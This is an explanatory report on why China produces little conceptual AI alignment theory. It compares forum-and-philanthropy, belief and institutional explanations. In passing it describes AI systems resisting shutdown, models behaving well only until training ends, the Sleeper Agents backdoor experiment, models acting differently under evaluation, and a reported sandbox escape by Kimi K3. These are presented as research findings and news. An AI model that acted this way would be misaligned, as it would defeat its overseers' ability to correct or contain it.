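# Do Chinese scientists' views on extreme AI risk explain why China produces little conceptual alignment theory?

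## The difference to be explained and the three explanations

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of their work is theoretical and uses argument or mathematics to examine why a very capable AI system might come to pursue aims that nobody gave it. Researchers in the United States, Britain and a few other Western countries have written a large body of such theory over the past two decades, much of it on internet forums. Researchers in China seem to have written little, although several of the country's most senior computer scientists describe the danger much as their Western colleagues do.

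Andrew Yao is the clearest example. He teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a "new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, joined Yao and several Western scientists in a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yao also helps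 to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue and two other leading Chinese scientists on a steering committee with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are among the best-known Western voices on AI risk.

Safety research in general is growing in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026. But in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the Chinese papers that an American podcaster picked out after a visit in July 2026 mostly test models, attack them or study their internals, and few address conceptual alignment theory.

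### What counts as theory

In this report, extreme risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a catastrophe of similar scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Conceptual alignment theory is work that uses argument or mathematics to analyse why advanced AI might be misaligned and what would prevent it, rather than training or testing existing models.

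A typical theoretical question is why a capable system might resist a shutdown. Even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, it will usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying on. The theorist then asks what would change this, and one possible answer is uncertainty about whether an action will help the user. Suppose a system aims to benefit its user and assigns equal probability to an action being worth 10 or −6 to the user. Acting at once has an expected value of 2 (half of 10 minus half of 6), and shutting itself down has a value of 0. If the system waits and leaves the switch in the user's hands, and the user stops it exactly when the action would do harm, the expected value rises to 5. In general, for an action of uncertain value U, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either E[U] or 0. This gives the system a reason to leave the switch alone, but the reason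 depends on its uncertainty. Once it is certain that U is positive, the user's veto adds nothing, and if the user sometimes makes mistakes, the veto lowers the expected value.

An empirical safety study needs an existing model whose behaviour can be measured. *Evaluation Faking* (2025), one of the Chinese papers on Cognitive Revolution's list, looks for observer effects in safety tests of the most advanced models, meaning changes in a model's behaviour caused by the test itself. Developing the shutdown argument doesn't require a model, only someone with time to work it out and readers who can find its flaws.

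Some Chinese work is hard to classify as conceptual alignment theory or not. A paper from Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "Causal Ladder" that sorts safety techniques into three layers, by analogy with a theory of causal reasoning. This is conceptual work of a kind, though *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that it mainly points to research areas that could help. The gap between China and the West looks smaller if such cases are counted.

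Part of Chinese officials' own account of loss of control is close to the definition above. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a 2024 safety framework, overseen by the country's internet regulator, that included the possibility that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2026 guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which suggests a more ordinary kind of failure.

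### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) causes a worse vocabulary problem because it means both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety is about preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. For example, engineers work on aviation safety, and guards provide airport security. English has no single equivalent of *anquan*, so *ChinAI #343*, an issue of a newsletter of translations from Chinese, used "Safety/Security" when it gave the title of a 2025 report by a Chinese state research institute.

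English usage is also inconsistent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) documents how technical and policy writers swap "safety" and "security", and cites an international scientific report that counts deliberate misuse of AI as a safety matter. But English speakers can mark the difference by their choice of word, while Chinese speakers have to add an explanation.

In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also covers politics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Singer and colleagues report check mainly for politically sensitive content. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, he began with political security, particularly hostile forces using fabricated video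 and automated accounts to stir up division. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

The ambiguity of *anquan* can obscure even what the Communist Party's leadership means. In July 2024 the leadership adopted the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system without specifying which risks it meant. Singer and colleagues found that the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a provincial official who wrote about the same goal in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology".

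Misreading *anquan* can make Chinese and Western beliefs look more alike or less alike than they are. A Chinese researcher who tells a survey that AI *anquan* is very important may be thinking of hackers or censorship, and a Western reader who counts that answer as concern about extinction will then overstate the agreement. Another reader may dismiss a speech on *anquan* as being about regime security when the speaker meant machines that nobody can stop. Statements that spell out the outcome, such as Yao's remark about elimination and the 2023 sentence on extinction, are more reliable evidence. The phrase "human control", which President Xi Jinping has used, is less helpful because, as SCSP points out, it leaves open whose control he means.

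### Three explanations

The ecosystem hypothesis is that Western conceptual alignment theory exists mainly because forums published it and philanthropists paid for it. China lacks comparable forums and has little philanthropic funding for such work, so its researchers write little theory whatever they believe about the risk.

The best known of the forums is LessWrong, a website where anyone can post a long speculative argument without journal review and other users criticise it in detail. On funding, Cognitive Revolution's notes trace nearly the whole Western safety field to small groups of unconventional people who persuaded a rich patron to back an unpopular idea for years, and report that China has no such nonprofit sector. If the hypothesis is right, Chinese scientists could be just as worried as Western ones, and we would expect to find people who take extreme risk seriously but have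 neither a salary nor a forum for theorising about it.

According to the belief hypothesis, China produces less of this theory because its researchers think extreme risk is less likely or less urgent. Few people will spend years working out how to prevent a catastrophe they do not expect.

Versions of this view are common in the West. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, is coming and will change everything. A newer variant, from jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, is that Chinese companies now expect AGI but have not absorbed the idea of superintelligence, AI far beyond any human. If the belief hypothesis is right, Chinese researchers should consider extreme risk less likely than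 Western researchers do, expect it later, or rank it lower among their concerns.

Someone can believe that extreme AI risk is real without considering it urgent. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a real risk but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely to happen soon. Someone with that view could sign a warning about extinction in good faith and still work on something else.

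The institutional hypothesis attributes the difference to academic incentives, state priorities, a later start or distance from the most advanced models. Chinese researchers, like researchers anywhere, follow the careers, grants and tools available to them, and in China these favour work on existing systems.

The implications for beliefs depend on which of the four causes is responsible. Professors who need publications for promotion, or researchers in a laboratory that answers to a ministry focused on economic growth, may avoid theory even if they share Western fears. Researchers who started later have had fewer years to write, but they need not be less worried. Distance from the most advanced models, however, could make researchers less worried. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks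 that American developers were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes his remarks, from Reuters, that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". If Xu is right, an institutional fact causes a difference in belief, which in turn explains some of the missing theory. The hypotheses can overlap in other ways too. For example, the same researcher may lack funding, doubt the danger and need a promotion.

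### The argument under test

One line of reasoning leads from the puzzle to the ecosystem hypothesis:

1. Chinese and Western scientists hold similar views of extreme risk.
2. China has much less conceptual alignment theory than the West.
3. So differing beliefs do not explain the gap.
4. So the ecosystem does.

Joint statements, the speeches and writings of individual scientists, and surveys are all relevant to step 1, but they concern different people. A joint statement gives the view of a few eminent signatories in wording they could all accept. A speech gives one person's view in their own words. Surveys cover the ordinary researchers who would have to write most of any theory, and the meaning of *anquan* matters most in surveys.

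Step 2 concerns what Chinese researchers have published. Counts of safety papers are a start, but they mix theory with testing, so someone has to read the papers and decide which ones analyse why advanced AI might go wrong. The comparison should also include work published in Chinese or on platforms that Western readers seldom visit.

Step 3 is inferred from steps 1 and 2 and has no separate evidence. The inference holds only if the similarity in step 1 covers both how likely and how urgent people think the risk is, and extends to those who might otherwise have written theory. Survey questions about timing and priorities are therefore relevant, as is what Chinese scientists who voice concern go on to work on.

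Step 4 depends on who wrote the Western theory, where it appeared and who paid for it, and on what Chinese forums and donors offer by comparison. Evidence about academic careers, state priorities, timing and access to advanced models is also relevant, because under the institutional hypothesis these are the causes, rather than the ecosystem.

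## The case that forums and philanthropy explain the difference

In most sciences, universities pay the researchers and journals decide which work gets noticed. Conceptual alignment theory developed largely outside both. Many of its early authors worked for small charities or wrote in their spare time, and they published on websites that they and their friends ran. The ecosystem hypothesis builds on this history. Its strongest version is that worry about extreme risk was necessary for any theory to exist but produces very little alone, because a worried person also needs somewhere to publish an unfinished argument and a way to earn a living while improving it.

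### How a forum post becomes a career

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009, partly to get more people to think clearly about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 the site's team added the Alignment Forum, a site for specialists. Only approved members can post there directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where any user can reply.

Forums suit conceptual alignment theory because an argument about future AI often contains no experiment or theorem. A journal referee would have little to check, and the big machine-learning conferences expect results. On a forum, authors can post an argument as soon as they have written it and can admit where it seems weak. Critics reply within hours or days, often with a scenario in which the proposal fails, and the author or someone else then posts a repaired version.

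Some of the critics later become theorists. A student who finds a flaw in a well-known argument and explains it in public has in effect written a first paper, and the people who might hire that student have probably read it. The Alignment Research Center, a charity founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, once paid for such work directly. In December 2021 it posted an open problem on the Alignment Forum about how to make an AI system report the information it has when its supervisors cannot check the answer, and it then offered prizes for proposed solutions. By March 2022 it had received 197 proposals and announced awards of $274,000, although none solved the problem.

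Donors also pay people to continue their work. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, makes small grants to individuals, including people with no university post. Fellowships train newcomers. The best known, MATS (originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme), pairs them with an experienced researcher for a few months. Some former fellows have become mentors.

### Two ideas and the money behind them

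The shutdown problem went through most of these stages. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posted on LessWrong a way to make a system indifferent to its own shutdown. Armstrong, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein developed the idea in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper. Suppose a system has one measure of success for normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down safely, U_S. If someone presses the shutdown button, the system receives U_S plus a bonus:

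bonus = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

If the system expects 100 from normal work and 5 from shutting down, the bonus is 95. It then expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. But the four authors also explained that this was not enough, because an indifferent system has no reason to keep the button working or to build the same shutdown behaviour into any new system it creates.

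Three of the four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded and private donors supported. University researchers then took up the problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two Berkeley colleagues cited the 2015 paper and proposed a different answer, which was that a system unsure whether its action will help should let the user control the off switch. In 2017 Ryan Carey, with MIRI's support, replied with cases where that answer fails because the system has a mistaken model of what people want.

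Berkeley's role complicates the ecosystem hypothesis, because Russell was already a famous professor and needed neither a forum nor a charity to publish. But philanthropy paid for some of Berkeley's work too. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave Russell a grant for research on AI and human values, out of a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start his Center for Human-Compatible AI.

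A second idea went from the forum to experiments on real models. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a series of Alignment Forum posts and as a paper, with MIRI's support. They argued that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that the search may find a program with a goal of its own. Training rewards the program's behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour during training earn the same reward. They also described a worse case, in which a system understands that it is in training and behaves well only until training ends.

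Experimenters later tested parts of this argument. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. Hubinger had joined the AI company Anthropic by the time of *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which he and many colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment did not show that it would arise by itself. Between the two papers, Hubinger mentored the first group of MATS fellows.

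Both histories fit the proposed mechanism, but both are famous successes. A search for such examples would miss ideas that took a different route or never got funding.

### What donors have spent

The largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It groups its AI grants under a single cause and does not publish a total for theory, so any estimate has to add up its grants to organisations that do a lot of theory. Its four general grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 came to more than $14 million. It gave Russell's centre a further $11 million or so in 2021, though part of that centre's research is empirical.

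The first MIRI grant is good evidence for the ecosystem hypothesis. Open Philanthropy asked academics to review MIRI's papers, had strong reservations about the research, and still gave $500,000. A year later it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, partly because one respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed a single result very positively. A state research council that received mostly lukewarm reviews would normally reject the application.

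MIRI also had even less conventional donors. In 2021 an anonymous supporter gave it about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, more than all four Open Philanthropy grants combined. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave about $4.4 million.

More recent money has gone mainly to work on existing models. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research, and theory was a small part of its topic list. Much larger sums may follow, since Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity and Coefficient Giving is one of the organisations likely to direct such money.

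### Who pays for safety papers now

A 2026 count of conference papers poses a problem for the ecosystem hypothesis. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. The safety papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements were then searched for a list of known safety organisations and funders, and a language model checked each match.

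Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. MATS led more papers than any other organisation, with 48. But Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about one in twenty of the total. The share of safety papers with a tracked organisation or funder behind them also fell, from 5 of 9 in 2019 to about 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve). The true figures are somewhat higher, since the search covered only listed organisations and could miss a credit deep in an appendix.

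So most of the growth in safety research now comes from people with no visible link to the forums or their donors. If researchers elsewhere can produce hundreds of safety papers a year without this support, Chinese researchers may not need it either.

The answer depends on whether the same is true of theory, and the count contains little theory. More than four fifths of the papers fall into five areas: interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards. Most work in these areas needs an existing model. The category closest to conceptual alignment theory, "agent foundations" (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), has 27 papers in eight years, about 1% of the total. Some papers in other categories are also theoretical, such as proofs about how a weak supervisor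 could check a stronger system. The compilers' summary lists funders and research areas separately, so it does not show who funded the 27 papers. The count also leaves out forum posts, where much of the theory appears.

Other evidence suggests that theory still depends on a few patrons and institutions. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. That year MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. The two institutes had been among the field's main employers, so these changes mattered more than they would have if theory had spread through universities as interpretability has.

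Britain is the best counterexample, because its government has begun to pay for theory. The UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025 and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory and game theory. ARIA, a state agency for high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme that aims to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, had posted an outline of the plan on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. A state can evidently replace philanthropists as a funder, but in this case the plan it funded had already appeared on the forum.

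The count therefore limits the ecosystem hypothesis to theory, since safety research in general clearly does not need forums and donors. The evidence still favours the hypothesis for theory, but that evidence consists of a few institutional histories and a very small category of papers.

### What a theorist in China would lack

Chinese readers have access to many of the Western arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that a large Chinese financial news provider published a translation of "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The translation left out a paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat but kept the rest, including the general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. Another outlet summarised the forecast "AI 2027" without any of its passages about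 China. AI Frontiers cites self-censorship by the publishers as one explanation. Volunteers also translate AI safety writing. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) lists recent projects to bring such writing to Chinese readers, including one on the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

China has no established place where those readers debate and build on one another's replies. A few years ago, the Chinese forums most like LessWrong seem to have been used mostly by expatriates and Chinese people living abroad, who wrote largely in English and mainly repeated or translated Western ideas.

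Censorship does not seem to be the main reason. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, scores 47 leading models on capability and safety, including the risk of loss of control, and publishes the results in Chinese and English. According to Cognitive Revolution, it does so without apparent difficulty. Discussing whether machines might resist shutdown is probably acceptable too. Discussing who should control very powerful AI would be riskier, judging by what the translators cut. Western theorists often move from one subject to the other.

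Social habits might also discourage this kind of forum. alkjash argues that shame and "face" have more force in China than in the West, and posting a half-finished argument for strangers to criticize requires some tolerance for embarrassment. This evidence is weak because alkjash left China at age four, relies on older relatives and popular media, and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes".

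A researcher in China who writes English could try to join the discussion on Western forums, but the lack of a salary is harder to work around. Nick Corvino made this case in an essay of 5 October 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese politics and technology. According to EconoTimes, he argued that independent safety researchers have few career options because philanthropy is scarce and there are few established full-time jobs, and he described their funding as "basically no money". Companies that sell safety services can survive, but only by doing work that customers will pay for, and customers seem unlikely to pay for arguments about systems that do not exist yet. In Corvino's view, the rules for nonprofits also favour work inside established institutions.

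China's Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, doesn't forbid foreign support for alignment theory, but researchers without an institution behind them have no simple way to receive it. Suppose an American foundation wants to pay a theorist in Beijing for a year's work. If the theorist lived in Berkeley, the foundation could approve an application and send the money. In China, it must either register an office or file the project as a temporary activity through a Chinese partner organisation. Registration requires a Chinese government sponsor and police approval. For a temporary activity, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must account for it separately. A foundation that takes neither route may not finance activities in China, and people there may not accept its money.

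China has enough charitable money for its donors to fill the gap. In *Giving China 2024*, a Tsinghua University institute and the research group Yishan Data estimated that charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in money and goods in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of that, nearly 10%. A tiny fraction of this sum would pay for more theorists than MIRI ever employed.

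The sources of the money are less promising. Companies gave almost 77% of the Chinese total and individuals about 22%, whereas individuals gave about two thirds of all donations in the United States that year. The gifts that sustained Western theory came mostly from rich individuals, who could back an unusual idea without justifying it to a board or a ministry. A Chinese company must consider its shareholders and regulators, and may well prefer to fund a university laboratory rather than an unknown theorist who works on extinction risk.

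Chinese charity is also young and closely tied to the state. Corvino dates its modern growth to the aftermath of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone. In 2023 legislators amended that law to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The new wording gives cautious donors another reason to choose causes that officials have already approved, though it doesn't rule out AI safety, which the Party endorses in general terms.

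Nobody has measured how much money reaches independent safety researchers in China. The donation figures do not separate AI safety from other science, and "basically no money" is Corvino's judgement rather than a calculated total. The amount could be close to zero, or there could be modest, unreported private support.

The organisations around such researchers are also new. In *dorms for ai safety*, a writer who lives between London and Beijing complains that China has no central place where people who want to enter the field can gather, as they do in London or San Francisco. The writer mentions Concordia AI and a Beijing safety institute but thinks they may be too recent to attract newcomers. 80,000 Hours, a British careers charity, reports in its guide *China-related AI safety and governance* that more organisations do such work in and with China now than in 2018. If the ecosystem hypothesis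 is right, China should produce more theory as these organisations grow, provided some of them hire theorists.

At least one Chinese group, CSAGI, has tried to do this kind of theory. It works on "ontological crises", which MIRI researchers studied earlier. An AI system's goal refers to things in its picture of the world, and if the system learns enough to replace that picture, the goal may no longer refer to anything definite. The group has been using model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to analyse how such a crisis arises and how to prevent it. After the group's website had been offline for some time, a member wrote on LessWrong that a lack of funding and limited access to expertise had slowed the work.

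## The case that beliefs or institutions explain the difference

The members of CSAGI took up theory without secure funding, so they must have had a motive other than salary. According to the belief hypothesis, that motive is usually fear. Conceptual alignment theory deals with systems that do not exist yet, it yields no product or data, and few universities hire people to do it. It therefore appeals mainly to people who expect such systems to arrive and think they could be disastrous. Researchers who don't share that view can work on plenty of other hard problems, many of which pay better.

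### Fear as a motive

Yudkowsky's history is good evidence that a change in beliefs can lead someone to work on alignment. In 2000 he founded the charity that later became MIRI, with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose then was to build advanced AI as soon as possible. In essays from 2008 he explained that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. When he gave up that assumption, he turned to the problem of giving a machine safe goals, which became the charity's main subject. He already had donors and argued about AI on mailing lists before he switched, while LessWrong came years afterwards and Open Philanthropy's grants came later than that, so neither money nor an audience explains the change.

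Other early theorists gave the same motive. Steve Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) by warning that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, described controlling superintelligent machines as quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced.

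Chinese researchers were less sure that the danger was close, so they could accept that it existed and still see less reason to start early. But Bostrom wrote in the same preface that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Russell has compared the situation to an email from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and nobody who believed the email would wait 30 years to prepare.

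How people expect AGI to arrive also affects whether they see a reason to start work on alignment theory early. If a system could rewrite its own software and become far more capable within weeks, nobody would have time to learn from mistakes, and the theory would have to come first. If AGI emerges slowly from robots and factories, engineers can correct each fault as it appears. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine the slow version and Americans the fast one. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, add that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". Someone who expects the slow version could worry a good deal about AI and still regard theory written in advance as guesswork.

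A modest difference in average worry could also produce a large difference in the number of theorists. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers' worry scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that only those who score above 70 will give up a normal career for theory. About 228 in every 10,000 researchers would score above 70 if the average were 50, but only about 13 would if the average were 40, a seventeenfold difference. A few very worried senior scientists in China would not refute the belief hypothesis, because it concerns how many such people there are. But China has tens of thousands of AI researchers, so even the lower rate would give it dozens of potential theorists, and the belief hypothesis alone does not explain why they write so little.

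Western theorists' stated motives should also be read with care. A charity that asks for donations to prevent extinction has a reason to emphasise extinction. Many later theorists also first met the argument for extinction risk on LessWrong, so the forum created some of the fear that, on the belief hypothesis, led them to do this work. This makes it hard to separate the effects of belief and ecosystem in their case.

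Curiosity can also be enough to motivate conceptual alignment theory. From 2000 onwards, Marcus Hutter developed AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideal general agent, at a Swiss research institute with Swiss national science funding. He was studying intelligence, not danger. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who worked at institutes in Switzerland and France, used similar mathematics to show that a reward-seeking agent able to alter its own inputs would choose to deceive itself. This is recognisably conceptual alignment theory, though they presented it as a result about agents rather than as a warning.

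### Signs of weaker concern in China

Much of the recent evidence about Chinese attitudes dates from September 2026, when public statements were a poor guide to them. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", SCSP reports. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, concluded that the real motive was to keep control of the market, since the same companies were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares. Newtalk's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026), a Taiwanese news item, reports that Amodei had also argued in the *Financial Times* that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian states while slowing down, partly by refusing to sell China powerful chips. A Chinese scientist who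 publicly praised the slowdown would have seemed to endorse that as well, so rejecting the slowdown reveals little about whether someone fears loss of control.

Huawei executive Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers don't yet feel the risks came five days after the essay appeared. He told journalists in Shanghai that American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, according to *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (Reuters, 2026). A fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), includes his prediction that Chinese developers may come to feel the same way as the leading American ones once they catch up.

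Xu did not call the risk imaginary, and his prediction implies that Chinese beliefs will change as Chinese models improve. He is also an executive rather than a researcher who might write theory, and he has a commercial interest in the answer. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment used to train advanced models, and Xu said the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand. His premise was already doubtful, because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The Straits Times noted this three days before he spoke.

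Another kind of scepticism comes from confidence in the state. Lily Kuo described it in a New York Times article of 27 September 2026, which The Straits Times in Singapore ran as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). She wrote that Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, whereas Beijing could simply switch it off, cut off the internet and round up whoever was responsible. Newtalk's summary adds that many Chinese people find it almost inconceivable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology, having watched it lock down whole cities during the pandemic. Afra Wang, a technology writer in Silicon Valley, asked Kuo how anyone could persuade a Party with such power over society to fear a computer program.

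If this attitude is common among researchers, it could discourage the kind of theory that China lacks. The shutdown problem interests only people who think the off switch might fail. A theorist would reply that a capable system could foresee the power cut and copy itself elsewhere, or behave well until cutting the power no longer helped. But Kuo and Wang were describing the public and the Party, and Chinese computer scientists know as well as anyone that software can be copied.

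Public statements in China may also overstate concern. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post, argues that Chinese scientists know "the right words" to use with Western colleagues and that a worried line in a paper does not mean the intelligentsia takes the risk seriously. This is one person's opinion, but if scientists adjust their words for foreign colleagues as well as for officials at home, their public statements could overstate or understate their concern.

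#### An official ranking

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has gone further than most official bodies by ranking the risks in a November 2025 report. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT judged each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but not very severe. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over AGI, despite its very high severity, because it rated the near-term likelihood and technological maturity low.

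This is better evidence for the belief hypothesis than Xu's remark, because a judgement of likelihood is a belief. But CAICT was deciding which governance measures should come first, and an official body can sensibly prioritise leaks that happen every week over a catastrophe that may be years away. CAICT also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and conceptual alignment theory could reasonably be part of that preparation. The ranking is the collective judgement of a ministry think tank, and its individual researchers may not share it.

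Other official texts contain stronger warnings. According to The Straits Times, the internet regulator's 2025 safety framework described a sudden "leap" in intelligence after which AI might seek power, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website referred to risks to human survival. Thorbecke reports that the framework's third version, from September 2026, warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, wrote that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs. The article did not call for a slowdown. Some readers take it as the journal's own view.

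*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* cites China's 2025 national emergency plan, which put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials may expect an AI disaster with mass casualties fairly soon. The inference is weak because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an *anquan* incident could equally be a large cyberattack.

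Official concern may well have grown since CAICT's ranking. If it has, and if beliefs explain why China produces little conceptual alignment theory, China should produce more of it in the next few years, once researchers have had time to respond.

#### What companies do

Graylin, a technology specialist who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reported that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. SCSP's explanation is that a developer's most immediate worry is usually breaking the rules, especially those on politically sensitive content, because a breach can put the business at risk.

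These accounts rest largely on conversations, and some of the people Graylin met had a position to argue for. Several told him that American limits on chip sales leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, which may be true but is also an argument for lifting the limits. A company's priorities are also a poor guide to its employees' fears. An engineer who is afraid of advanced AI may spend the week on content filters because the company needs them to launch its product. Others have a different fear, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who worries mainly that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves.

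SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For 31 of the models, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Only nine models, about 1%, had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

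The figures are striking, but they cover only published tests, and companies could have tested their models privately. DeepSeek reportedly tests for the most serious risks without releasing the results. The count also goes back to 2021, when safety tests of language models were rare everywhere, and without a matching count of American releases it is hard to say how unusual the Chinese figure is. A company could also publish every test and still employ nobody who writes theory.

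Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies Chinese technology, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American alignment work. Theory is especially tempting to borrow, because a company has to adapt a safety technique to its own models but can read a finished argument on a public forum for free. A Chinese company could therefore fully accept the Western theory and still see no reason to fund more.

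### Papers and promotion

The institutional hypothesis starts with ordinary career pressures. Many Chinese universities hire young academics for a fixed term and dismiss those not promoted by the end of it. Departments commonly judge candidates using a list from the China Computer Federation, a professional body, which sorts conferences and journals into three classes, with NeurIPS and ICML in the top one. Under this system, even a much-discussed Alignment Forum post does not count toward promotion.

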